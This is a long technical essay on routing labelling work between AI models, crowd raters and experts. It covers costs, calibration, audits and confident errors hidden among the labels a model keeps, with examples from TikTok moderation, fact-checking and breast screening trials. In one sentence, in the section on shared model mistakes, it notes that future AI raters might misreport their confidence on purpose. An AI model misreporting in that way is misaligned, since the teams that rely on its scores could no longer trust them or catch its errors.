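Low agreement can also mean that an item has no settled answer. When Agarwal and colleagues rechecked 50 statements from their fact-checking database, they disputed the reference labels of three and found too little information to decide another three. Such items are probably more common in an expert's queue than in the whole collection, because raters and models also disagree about them.

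If experts would split evenly on whether an item is accurate, a $10 label from one of them is no more likely than a coin toss to match another expert's view. The label may still be worth buying because it provides a decision. A moderation team, for instance, has to keep or remove a post and may want a named person to take responsibility for the choice.

When many items raise the same question, an expert can settle them all with one ruling. In *WhoSaidIt*, much of the change in the gender labels came from deciding whether to infer a speaker's gender from the gender of their partner. Either answer is a convention, but applying the same one everywhere makes the labels consistent. When a text remained ambiguous under the guidelines, the senior expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. That rule gives every text a label, but the finished dataset doesn't show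 which texts were ambiguous. A team could record the disagreement alongside the label, so later users can exclude those items or treat them as uncertain.

### The missing test of all three tiers

A brief search found no experiment that tests the whole chain from a model to assisted non-experts to experts. Jain and colleagues tested only the first two tiers. *CrowdAgent* (2025) comes close. It uses a large language model, a smaller model that filters the larger model's labels, and human experts for the items with the lowest confidence, but it has no assisted non-experts. *WhoSaidIt* uses annotators and a senior expert, but the annotators judge without help and the paper doesn't measure what each tier adds.

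The DeepMind results imply an upper limit on what an expert tier could have added. Assisted raters still got about 43 of the uncertain sentences wrong. If experts had corrected all of these, accuracy on the whole collection would have risen from 91.3% to about 93.5%. The remaining errors, about 125, were among the 1,638 sentences that the model kept, so raters could not have passed them to experts.

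## How much routing saves

A router that keeps 85% of items with the model cuts the cost of labelling by less than 85%. The model still has to run on every item, including those it passes on, and the team needs trusted labels to set the threshold and to check the items the model keeps.

### The full bill

For N items, the total cost is:

total = N × m + N × (1 − k) × h + C × r + N × k × a × r

- m is the price of running the model on one item
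- k is coverage, the share of items the model keeps
- h is the price of a human label on a deferred item
- C is the number of items in the calibration set
- a is the share of kept items that people audit
- r is the price of a trusted label for calibration or an audit

With several human tiers, the second term becomes a sum of each tier's price times the number of items it labels.

Suppose the model keeps 85% of the items and costs 1% as much as a person. The calibration set contains 2% of all items, people audit 5% of the items the model keeps, and a trusted label costs the same as an ordinary human label. The table gives each cost as a share of the cost of having people label everything.

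| Cost | Share | Saving so far |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on deferred items | 15% | 85% |
| Model calls on all items | 1% | 84% |
| Calibration labels | 2% | 82% |
| Audits of kept items | 4.25% | 78% |

The audits cost more than four times as much as the model. They would cost even more with reference labels like DeepMind's, which came from three trained people per sentence. If a trusted label costs as much as three ordinary ones, the saving falls to 65%.

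A smaller collection needs a calibration set of the same size, because the margin of error depends on the number of labels in the sample. A set of 1,000 items is 2% of a collection of 50,000 but 20% of one of 5,000. In the smaller collection the saving would be about 64%, even though the team can use the calibration labels as final labels.

### Deferred items take longer

The price in the formula should be that of a label on a deferred item, which is often higher than the average price because deferred items are harder. The DeepMind fact-checking experiments give a rough idea of the difference. Jain and colleagues report that crowd workers made 25.2 ratings an hour (about 2.4 minutes each) on the whole collection, and 14.2 an hour (about 4.2 minutes each) in the second round, which used only the 611 sentences with a model confidence of 0.75 or less.

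At these speeds, rating each of the 1,918 sentences once takes 76 hours, and rating only the 280 that the router would send to people takes 20 hours. Routing therefore cuts the number of items people rate by 85% but their hours by only about 74%. If the team in the example above pays by the hour and its deferred items are slow to the same degree, its saving falls from 78% to 67%.

The 74% is only an estimate. Nine of the ten groups in the second round had AI help to read, which slowed them down, so difficulty explains only part of the gap. The third round was slower still, at 13.0 ratings an hour, although its unassisted group rated the whole collection. But the 280 deferred sentences had the lowest confidence of the 611 and may have taken longer to rate. A team can get a better figure for its own task by timing people on a few dozen deferred items before it sets a budget.

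### Savings on benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues found that HyPAC saved 46% to 86% compared with having experts label everything. They counted each expert label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed the models to write. In a version with commercial prices, they charged each expert label at the reasoning model's rate for that many tokens. With their 32-billion-parameter models, that is about 0.2 yuan, or 3 US cents, per label.

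Real experts cost far more than that, so this assumption understates HyPAC's saving. At a higher expert price, the models would make up a smaller part of the bill.

Leaving out the calibration labels makes the saving look larger. People labelled 90% of each calibration set, and on three of the five benchmarks that set was larger than the test set. The last column below treats both sets as one collection. It counts the human labels used in calibration and assumes that the router labels everything else at the reported saving.

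| Benchmark | Calibration items | Test items | Reported saving | Saving on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 500 | 2,500 | 49% | 42% |
| Mathematics | 300 | 200 | 79% | 36% |
| Harder mathematics | 300 | 421 | 73% | 45% |
| Logic puzzles | 450 | 300 | 46% | 21% |
| Programming | 100 | 64 | 86% | 39% |

These benchmarks are much smaller than most labelling projects. With 10,000 mathematics problems and the same 300 calibration items, the saving would be about 76%, close to the reported figure.

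The savings also depend on having capable models. Zeng and colleagues tried HyPAC on the logic puzzles with two small Llama-based models, which were right 13% and 35% of the time. Routing cost 20% more than using experts alone, because the experts had to label most of the puzzles after both models had used tokens on them. If an expert label costs 3 cents, that loss is about half a cent per puzzle, so routing would roughly break even if a label cost $10.

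*CrowdAgent*, the 2025 system that combines language models, small trained models and people, reports savings of 75% to 83% compared with using people alone. The task was to judge whether a sentence fits a picture and its caption. People labelled about 590 of the 4,000 items, and the final labels were 88.45% accurate. At 1.5 cents per human label, the system cost $11.77, compared with $53.07 for people alone, a saving of 78%. The reported range covers five prices per human label, from 1 cent to about 21 cents. The saving changes little with the price because human labels make up most of the cost with or without the system.

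The $53.07 is the price of 3,538 labels, or 88.45% of the collection. The comparison therefore assumes that people are always right and stop when they have labelled just enough items to match CrowdAgent's accuracy. If people are always right, they could label all 4,000 items correctly for $60. That is $48 more than CrowdAgent for 462 fewer errors, or about 10 cents per error avoided. Real crowd workers make mistakes, so the true price would be higher, but at 1.5 cents a label, a team that cares about accuracy seems to have little reason to route at all.

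CrowdAgent's cost also leaves out the 500 trusted labels it uses to judge each labeller. Including them at 1.5 cents each would reduce the saving from 78% to 64%. A team that already has such labels from a similar project wouldn't have to pay for them again.

### Video moderation at TikTok

TikTok labels about 200,000 short videos a day, partly to train its moderation models and partly to estimate how common each kind of violation is. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company moved some of this work to models. The system accepts the model's label if the predicted probability of a violation is very high or very low, and people label the rest.

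Chen and colleagues report how much human labour this saved on three kinds of content and estimate the money saved. Their estimate includes the model's cost only for videos where the router keeps the model's label. But the model has to assess every video before the router can decide whether to keep its label, so the last two columns include the model's cost for every video.

| Content | Labour saved | Reported cost saving, own model | Own model charged on every video | Commercial model charged on every video |
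|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive | 27% | 25% | 20% | Loss of 7% to 24% |
| Clickbait | 52% | 48% | 45% | 1% to 18% |
| Inappropriate promotion | 85% | 79% | 78% | 34% to 51% |

The correction is small for TikTok's own model, which costs 6.8% as much as a person, but large for commercial models, which cost 34% to 51% as much. On sexually suggestive videos, a commercial model would cost more than it saved. The commercial figures are projections, because TikTok doesn't send users' videos to outside companies.

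"Labour saved" here means the largest share of videos the model can label while overall quality stays at least as good as with people alone. This demanding standard explains much of the difference between the three rows. Because the measure counts videos rather than hours, the saving in paid time will be smaller if the deferred videos take longer to label than the others.

For clickbait, this measure doesn't count the extra work of second labels. One person used to label each video. In the new system, a second person also labels a deferred video if the first disagrees with the model. If that happened on 30% of deferred videos, for example, the labour saved would fall from 52% to about 38%.

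For sexually suggestive videos, Chen and colleagues searched for the best pair of thresholds on a test set and found one that would save 38.2% of the labour, but they report saving 27% after deployment. They don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that they picked the best of many pairs without a safety margin. Also, about half the test videos were violations, compared with roughly 10% of the training videos.

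The formula leaves out the cost of building the model. TikTok trained its classifiers on between 1 million and 5 million human-labelled videos for each kind of content. A company that has been labelling by hand already has such data, but a new project would have to buy it. TikTok's guidelines also change often, sometimes monthly, and a classifier trained on the old rules then needs new labels. This is partly why TikTok added a language model that takes the guidelines as input.

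Audits matter less to this comparison because TikTok audits accepted model labels at the same rate as human labels, and would need to do so with or without routing.

### Field trials in breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence than labelling projects, because its trials measure both the work saved and the cancers missed. Earlier evidence came from stored images. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a system from Vara that passed a mammogram to a radiologist whenever its confidence was too low to rule out a suspicious finding. The developers tested it on 1,193,197 past mammogram studies. Such a test can't show how radiologists behave when they work with the system.

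The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that, in the trial's first results, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44%.

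Radiologists using AI also found more cancers. A 2026 systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

*Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Counting them is a better test of how much a screening programme misses than its detection rate, which can rise because the programme finds cancers that might never have caused harm. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

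This 12% reduction could be chance. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and did. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI did not increase false alarms.

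The 44% is the drop in readings, and nobody measured the time saved. The researchers calculated that one radiologist would need 4.6 months less to do the work, assuming 50 mammograms an hour. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the software removed second readings mainly from low-risk mammograms, which are probably quicker to read. Any time saved is still valuable in Sweden, where breast radiologists are scarce.

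MASAI also had no kept items, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Its saving came from replacing two readers with one. A programme that already uses a single reader would save no readings this way, though it might still find more cancers. The systematic review describes a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. In that study, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000.

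The AITIC trial came closer to full routing. Its software classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. All 31,301 women's mammograms also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two approaches directly. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

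It also called back 14.8% more women for further examination, and the trial did not show that its recall rate was acceptably close to the standard one. Each recall costs money and causes worry, and the fall in reading workload doesn't account for the extra examinations.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy and standard reading together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy alone found 54 of them, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in mammograms that the software had rated low-risk, so no radiologist looked at them under the AI strategy. The researchers know about these 11 only because radiologists read every mammogram in the standard arm.

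Together, the trials suggest that routing can save between two fifths and two thirds of the reading in programmes that use two readers, without finding fewer cancers. They don't show how much money it saves, because a count of readings leaves out the price of the software and the cost of extra recalls and treatment.

### What the saving is compared with

Most of these figures compare routing with having people label everything. That is the right comparison for a team that would otherwise do so, but many teams would use crowd workers or accept the model's labels. The earlier worked example, with 10,000 chatbot sentences, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In that example, an expert label costs $10, a rater's label $0.50 and an error $40.

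The last column below adds a calibration set of 1,000 sentences and audits of 5% of the remaining kept sentences, with experts doing both.

| Routing compared with | Labels only | Labels plus errors | Calibration and audits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on everything | 94% less | 85% less | 73% less |
| Assisted raters on everything | 15% more | 50% less | 10% less |
| Model on everything | Over 500 times as much | 47% less | 5% less |

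Routing is clearly better than experts in every column. It costs more for labelling than raters or the model, and is worthwhile only because it prevents errors. The $13,600 cost of the trusted labels offsets most of that benefit and is more than twice the $5,800 cost of the routed labels.

Whether that expense is reasonable depends on the size of the collection. With the same number of trusted labels, routing would cost more than using the model alone for collections smaller than about 9,000 sentences, but 47% less for a million sentences. This assumes the number of audited items stays fixed as the collection grows. Auditing 5% of the kept items at $10 each would add about $400,000 to the cost of labelling a million sentences, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to choose the size of an audit.

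The comparison makes routing look slightly worse than it is, because a team that relies on the model alone also needs some trusted labels to find out how often the model is wrong.

The choice of comparison matters just as much in the DeepMind data. Routing to unassisted raters clearly beat having them check every sentence. But routing took about 1,540 ratings to make about 30 fewer errors than the model alone. At the speeds above, each error avoided took two to four hours of work. At $15 an hour, one of the rates in CrowdAgent's comparison, that would cost roughly $30 to $55 per error, before any payment for calibration.

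Comparing routing with the model alone will matter more as models improve, because fewer teams will consider it realistic to have humans label everything. For GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that avoiding one error took about 35 human labels.

### When routing costs more than it saves

If a trusted label costs the same as an ordinary one, the cost formula gives a simple test. Routing is cheaper than having people label everything when

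coverage × (1 − share audited) > model price + calibration share

where the model price is a fraction of the human price and the calibration share is the number of calibration items divided by all items. In the first example, coverage only has to exceed 3.2%. With a model at 1% of the human price, it is therefore hard to lose money compared with people, even if the model keeps few items.

Routing saves less when the model is expensive. At the top of TikTok's range for commercial models, the model costs 51% as much as a human, so it must handle more than half of the videos itself before routing saves anything. Calibration and audits raise that share further. Long reasoning could push the model's relative cost this high on tasks where human labels cost only a cent or two.

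Repeated calibration also reduces the saving. In the first example, a team that receives 10,000 items a month and labels 1,000 of them each month to check its threshold saves about 72% instead of 78%. At 2,000 items a month, half would go into the calibration set, and the saving would fall to about 40%. A team with so few items could calibrate less often, but would then take longer to notice that the model had become less accurate.

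Routing loses money compared with using the model alone when avoiding an error costs more than the error itself would. Before building anything, a team can have people label a few hundred low-confidence items, count how many errors they correct and how many they introduce, and divide the cost of the labels by the difference to estimate the cost per error avoided.

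## Why errors stay hidden among kept items

A team can total its labeling costs but not the errors among kept items, because nobody checks those items. In the worked example with 10,000 chatbot sentences, the model keeps the 8,000 easy ones, and the team believes 1% of those labels are wrong. If the true figure is 8%, the kept items contain 640 wrong labels instead of the 80 the team expects.

| | What the team believes | What is true |
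|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on easy sentences | 80 | 640 |
| Raters' errors on medium sentences | 150 | 150 |
| Experts' errors on hard sentences | 25 | 25 |
| Error rate of the whole collection | 2.55% | 8.15% |
| Labels, per item | $0.58 | $0.58 |
| Labels plus errors at $40, per item | $1.60 | $3.84 |

The raters and experts receive the same 2,000 sentences either way. They disagree with the model just as often and cost the same, so their work doesn't reveal the 560 extra errors. If the team knew about these errors, it would send the easy sentences to raters, who are wrong on only 4% of them. That would lower the total cost by about $8,800, which is more than the $5,800 the team spends on labels.

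The finished collection doesn't reveal the problem either. If a team reused it as a calibration set, they would measure the model as 100% accurate on kept items, because the team would be comparing the model's labels with themselves.

If an update makes the model more confident but no more accurate, fewer items go to people and labelling costs less, so the system can look better even though it has become worse.

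### Where the errors were at DeepMind

Every sentence in the Google DeepMind fact-checking data had a reference label, so we can count the errors that routing would have hidden. We calculated the counts below from the accuracy figures in the paper by Jain and colleagues, so they may be off by a sentence or two.

| | Sentences | Model's errors | Errors left after assisted raters |
|---|---|---|---|
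| Kept (confidence above 0.62) | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| Deferred | 280 | 111 | 43 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 168 |

More than half of the model's errors were on sentences above the confidence threshold. After the raters labeled the deferred sentences, about three quarters of the remaining errors were in the kept ones. Even perfect labels on the deferred sentences would therefore have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

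The share of errors that routing hides varies a lot between systems. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small model on 1,218 questions about clinical trial results. Bondi and colleagues deferred fewer than 1% of their wildlife photographs and estimated that this would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about 3.

| Task | Items deferred | Error rate on kept items | Model's errors that routing keeps |
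|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 20% | 2.6% | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Fact-checking at DeepMind | 15% | 7.6% | 125 of 236 (53%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.9% | 2.2% | About 3,300 of 3,800 (86%) |

Deferring more items helps, but the confidence scores also have to rank errors below correct answers. The clinical-trial model's scores did this very well, with no errors among its 427 most confident answers.

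Most of DeepMind's hidden errors probably had confidence scores only a little above the 0.62 threshold. The model's confidence was 0.75 or less on 611 sentences, 331 of which were above the threshold. If the scores for those 331 were perfectly calibrated, between 25% and 38% of their labels would be wrong, or 83 to 126 errors. Jain and colleagues describe the scores as only "fairly well-calibrated", so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that these sentences, a fifth of those kept, contained most of the hidden errors.

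Sending those sentences to unassisted raters wouldn't have helped. Routing to them beat the model alone only at thresholds below 0.74. By 0.74, the raters' extra mistakes on the added sentences had cancelled out the roughly 30 errors they corrected on the least certain ones.

### Expected errors and overconfidence

A working system will make some confident errors. One in ten labels with 90% confidence should be wrong, and a team that sets its threshold at 90% has accepted this. Research on confident errors, usually called *unknown unknowns*, often counts every error above a chosen threshold. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) object that many of these errors only show that the scores are accurate, and are more concerned with errors beyond the number the scores predict.

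Their measure, the *standardized discovery ratio*, compares the errors people find in a set of checked items with the errors to expect from the scores:

ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the checked items

The ratio of actual to predicted errors is modelled on a medical statistic that compares deaths among a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. Suppose the 8,000 easy sentences have an average confidence of 99%, so the scores predict 80 errors. If people checked every sentence and found 640 errors, the ratio would be 8, and the 560 errors beyond the predicted 80 would be due to overconfidence.

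On the empathy task, 62% of Jev's confident labels were wrong, more than six times the expected maximum of 10%.

Both kinds of error are hidden in routine work, but the team can estimate the number of expected errors from the scores and decide whether to accept them. To remove them, it needs a stricter threshold, a better model or a score that ranks items better. To estimate the excess, the team has to check some kept items. It can then recalibrate the scores, separately for each kind of item if necessary.

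A ratio close to 1 can be misleading, because overconfidence on one kind of item may cancel out underconfidence on another.

### Confident errors on TikTok comments

Many teams use language models to label training data for a smaller, cheaper classifier. This can put more of the classifier's errors above the threshold. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, where the task was to decide whether German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties were hostile to immigrants.

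A language model first picked out 25,974 comments about immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these, at $0.083 per label. Several workers labelled each of 1,200 comments to provide reference labels, and the other 3,800 got one label each and served as training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for about $0.001 each. The open model Qwen3.5 labelled all but 136 of them, for roughly $0.003 each at cloud prices. The workers and both models judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

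Hakimi and colleagues then trained four small language models as classifiers on each set of labels, with ten runs for each combination. On three of the four, training on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 gave better results than training on the 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. But the classifiers trained on labels from language models were more confident when they were wrong. The table shows the share of each classifier's errors made with confidence above 0.90.

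| Classifier | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels | Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 8% | 20% | 29% |
| ModernGBERT | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| gbert-base | 9% | 11% | 39% |
| xlm-r-base | 2% | 18% | 21% |

Across the four classifiers, the ranges are 2–14% for human labels, 11–30% for GPT-5.2 and 21–39% for Qwen3.5. Based on the study's error counts, that is an average of about 17, 36 and 61 confident errors in a test set of 1,020 comments. A moderation team with a threshold of 0.90 would therefore miss about twice as many errors with classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels as with those trained on human labels, even though the GPT-5.2 classifiers made slightly fewer errors in total.

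Hakimi and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to training on labels from language models. The amount of data may also have contributed, because the classifiers trained on human labels had less than a sixth as many examples. Another likely reason is that a language model labels similar comments more consistently than six crowd workers do. Training on consistent labels tends to make a classifier confident, even where the labels are consistently wrong.

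These percentages don't show that the scores are worse at ranking errors. A classifier that is more confident about everything will put more correct labels above 0.90, as well as more wrong ones, and a stricter threshold may be enough to fix the problem. But a team shouldn't keep its old threshold after switching to cheaper training labels.

### Items unlike the training data

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates one cause of overconfidence with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

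The usual ways to improve a model don't correct this. In *active learning*, people label the items the model is least sure about, and the model trains on those labels. White dogs never come up, because the model is sure about them. Confidence routing has the same weakness, since the human labels it collects are also for low-confidence items.

Errors of this kind tend to occur in clusters. If one white dog is mislabeled, most of the others probably are too. Similarly, a fact-checking model might be wrong about every sentence that depends on a law changed after its training. In a large collection, a cluster can contain hundreds of errors and still barely change the average accuracy.

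Maurer and Bennette measured overconfidence in four classifiers whose training data lacked some kinds of item. One was trained to classify Amazon reviews of electronics and then tested on reviews of books. Another was trained to recognise cats and dogs from images that included no black cats. In both, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest at high confidence. In the other two, which classified sentences from film reviews and summaries, it was largest at fairly low confidence. A strict confidence threshold would therefore have helped with the film sentences but much less with the book reviews and black cats.

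### Rare groups

Raising the threshold usually makes the kept labels more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for a small group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using photographs of celebrities and a model that recognised hair colour but had learned to associate it with gender. In the group with the lowest accuracy, labels with higher confidence were more likely to be wrong.

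Their explanation uses the *margin* of each label, which is the model's confidence if the label is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model keeps right labels with a margin of at least τ and wrong labels with a margin of −τ or less. Raising the threshold removes items from the middle of the margin distribution, so whether the remaining labels are mostly right or mostly wrong depends on which tail is larger.

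Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average margin is 1 in the main group and −0.25 in a small group that makes up 5% of the items. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, a threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 88%.

| | Accuracy with no threshold | Share kept at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
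| Main group | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Small group | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| All items | 82% | 51% | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, while accuracy in the small group falls by 8. The small group makes up 3% of the kept items but has a third of their errors. Jones and colleagues proved that a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%, as long as the group's margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a condition bell curves satisfy.

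A group can also fall behind others when its own accuracy rises. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Jones and colleagues raised the threshold until the model kept half the items. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75%, but in the next worst it rose from 77% to 95%.

Hidden errors may fall in the group that matters most. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been treated yet. On chest X-rays, a stricter confidence threshold sometimes raised accuracy in the worst-performing group and sometimes lowered it.

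Training can prevent much of this. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise error in whichever group had the highest error rate, and a stricter threshold then improved accuracy in every group. This method requires each training item's group, which a team may not know or may not have recorded.

Another remedy is to set an error limit for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a method that kept every group within its limit, but a group with more errors gets fewer automatic answers. In a labelling project, this mostly just raises the cost, because people label the remaining items.

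Hidden errors can be a fairness problem when the items are decisions about people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a two-track system in which people get AI-assisted decisions if the model's predictions about them are confident, and unaided human decisions otherwise. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measures both coverage and error in each group under a single shared threshold. Teams should do the same, because a group with high coverage and many errors is much harder to notice than one whose items often go to people.

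### Mistakes that models share

A second model costs little to run as a check on the kept labels, but it may miss the most confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three fast language models on 5,003 judgements of texts such as student essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider, Perplexity's open reproduction of Jev, the figure was 86.5%, compared with about 48% if errors had been independent.

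Larger models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what would happen if Jev passed its uncertain items to one of the language models. Even with the best thresholds, chosen using the human labels, this routing was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model.

The overlap is smaller on other tasks. The clinical-trial model got 89 questions wrong. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, answered 37 of them correctly and got the other 52 wrong too. Using Gemma as a second model would have exposed some of these errors, but it would also have raised false alarms on another 100 questions, which Gemma got wrong and the smaller model got right.

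The TikTok study found a misconception that several models share. Crowd workers judged 33% of comments about border control to be hostile to immigrants, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2 and 88% for Qwen3.5. Many of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged, at least with a simpler prompt, attacked politicians or policies instead. Only 51 comments were about border control, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all four combinations of model and prompt flagged far too many.

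Asking a model to reconsider its own labels is probably even less useful. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident when they assess their own answers. A model's confidence also offers no protection if the model misreports on purpose, a possibility that Jain and colleagues raise for future AI raters.

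### When the reference label is wrong

Some apparent errors are correct labels that differ from a wrong or arbitrary reference label. This may explain part of the overlap that Rao and Callison-Burch found, since models that agree on the correct answer all seem wrong when the reference label is mistaken. Their set of essays by language learners has a related problem, because they averaged the raters' scores and rounded to the nearest level, rounding halves up. Of these averages, 47% were exactly halfway between two levels, and in those cases a model that chose the lower, equally good level was counted as wrong.

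Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent expert to relabel 120 of their reference comments. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88% of them: 96% where the crowd was unanimous and 72% elsewhere. The classifiers were wrong on nearly a fifth of the test comments, so disputed labels could account for a sizeable part of those errors.

One of those comments used a familiar quotation about taking people as they are, followed by a sarcastic emoji and *Leitkultur*, a German term for a dominant culture to which immigrants should adapt. The sarcasm could be aimed at tolerance or at the demand to adapt. The classifiers trained on the three sets of labels all chose the same reading, with confidences of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.92, but the reference label was different. A router would probably have kept this comment, even though people could reasonably disagree about its meaning.

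Wrong reference labels do more harm when they match the model's mistakes. If the model and the people who label the calibration set both believe a popular misquotation is genuine, the model's error is marked correct and left out of the measured error rate. Auditors who share the belief won't find it either.

A calibration set can also leave out awkward items. DeepMind dropped any sentence that at least one of its three trained raters thought needed no assessment. This makes sense in an experiment, but a working router would have to handle those sentences, and the published accuracy doesn't cover them.

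### Training on kept labels

A finished collection often becomes training data for the next model. If the easy sentences in the worked example have an 8% error rate, the collection contains 815 wrong labels, 640 of them from the old model. A new model trained on these labels learns to repeat the mistakes. It will probably also be more confident about them, which puts its confidence scores further above the threshold.

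*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term *confirmation bias* for a model reinforcing its own mistakes by training on them. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) shows how this can happen. A small model produced seven answers per item, and the system kept the majority answer if its confidence was above 0.5. It then trained the model on the kept answers and repeated the process. Accuracy fell. The suggested reason is that the seven answers were nearly identical, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, and training reinforced the early mistakes.

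Training on confident errors doesn't always do harm. In *MILES* (2026), a system learned from its confident answers to competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 60.3% when it used all of those answers and 60.0% when it used only the correct ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. However, this training changed only the component that selects stored instructions, not the language model itself, so the result is weak evidence about retraining the model that labels the items.

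Mixing human labels into the training data reduces the risk. The 2019 paper recommends including a minimum number in every batch, so that the model keeps receiving correct examples. It also recommends training on probabilities instead of definite labels, which makes the model less likely to overfit its own mistakes.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) instead uses a stricter threshold for new training labels in parts of the data where the language model is less reliable. This could help with clusters of errors like the white dogs, if the team can estimate reliability in each part. A team should at least record which tier produced each label, so that anyone who later trains on the collection can leave out the kept items or give them less weight.

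## Finding the errors among kept items

The simplest way to look for confidently wrong labels is a random audit, in which experts label a random sample of kept items and the team counts how often the model was wrong.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose experts check n random kept items and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

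(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean checks, a team can say that the error rate is below 1%, but "below 0.1%" takes 3,000. The size of the collection hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Each error found raises the bound:

| Errors found | Upper bound, 300 checks | Upper bound, 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
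| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

A small audit can expose a high error rate, but it is a poor way to prove that errors are rare. In the worked example, the team believed that 1% of its 8,000 kept sentences were wrong, when in fact 8% were. Fifty random checks would find about four errors, with less than a 2% chance of finding none. But a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of showing no errors in 300 checks, so a team that requires an error-free sample will usually reject it, even though it meets a 1% limit.

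Repeating an audit after it fails makes a lucky pass more likely, just as testing many thresholds does. If the true error rate is 1%, ten samples of 300 items have a 40% chance of including at least one with no errors. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found a similar mistake in a common way of deciding when to stop searching legal documents. Teams estimate after every batch what share of the relevant documents they have found, and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. In a simple case with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, they would stop after finding about 45% on average. A team should therefore decide before it starts how large its audit will be and how many times it will look at the results.

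### When auditors make mistakes

The rule of three assumes perfect auditors. Suppose 1% of the kept labels are wrong, and auditors catch all of these but also wrongly reject 3% of the right labels. They will report errors on

1% + 99% × 3% ≈ 4%

of the items, and three quarters of the reports will be false alarms. Even a perfect model would get about nine reported errors in 300 checks.

Subtracting the false alarms works only if the team knows their rate precisely. If the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, a measured error rate of 4% fits any true error rate from zero to 2%. A better method is to have a second expert judge the rejected items. In 300 checks there would be about 12 of these, and the second expert should clear nearly all of the nine false alarms if the two experts' mistakes are unrelated. Adding some accepted items to this second batch keeps the second expert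 from guessing the first verdict and shows whether the first expert missed any errors.

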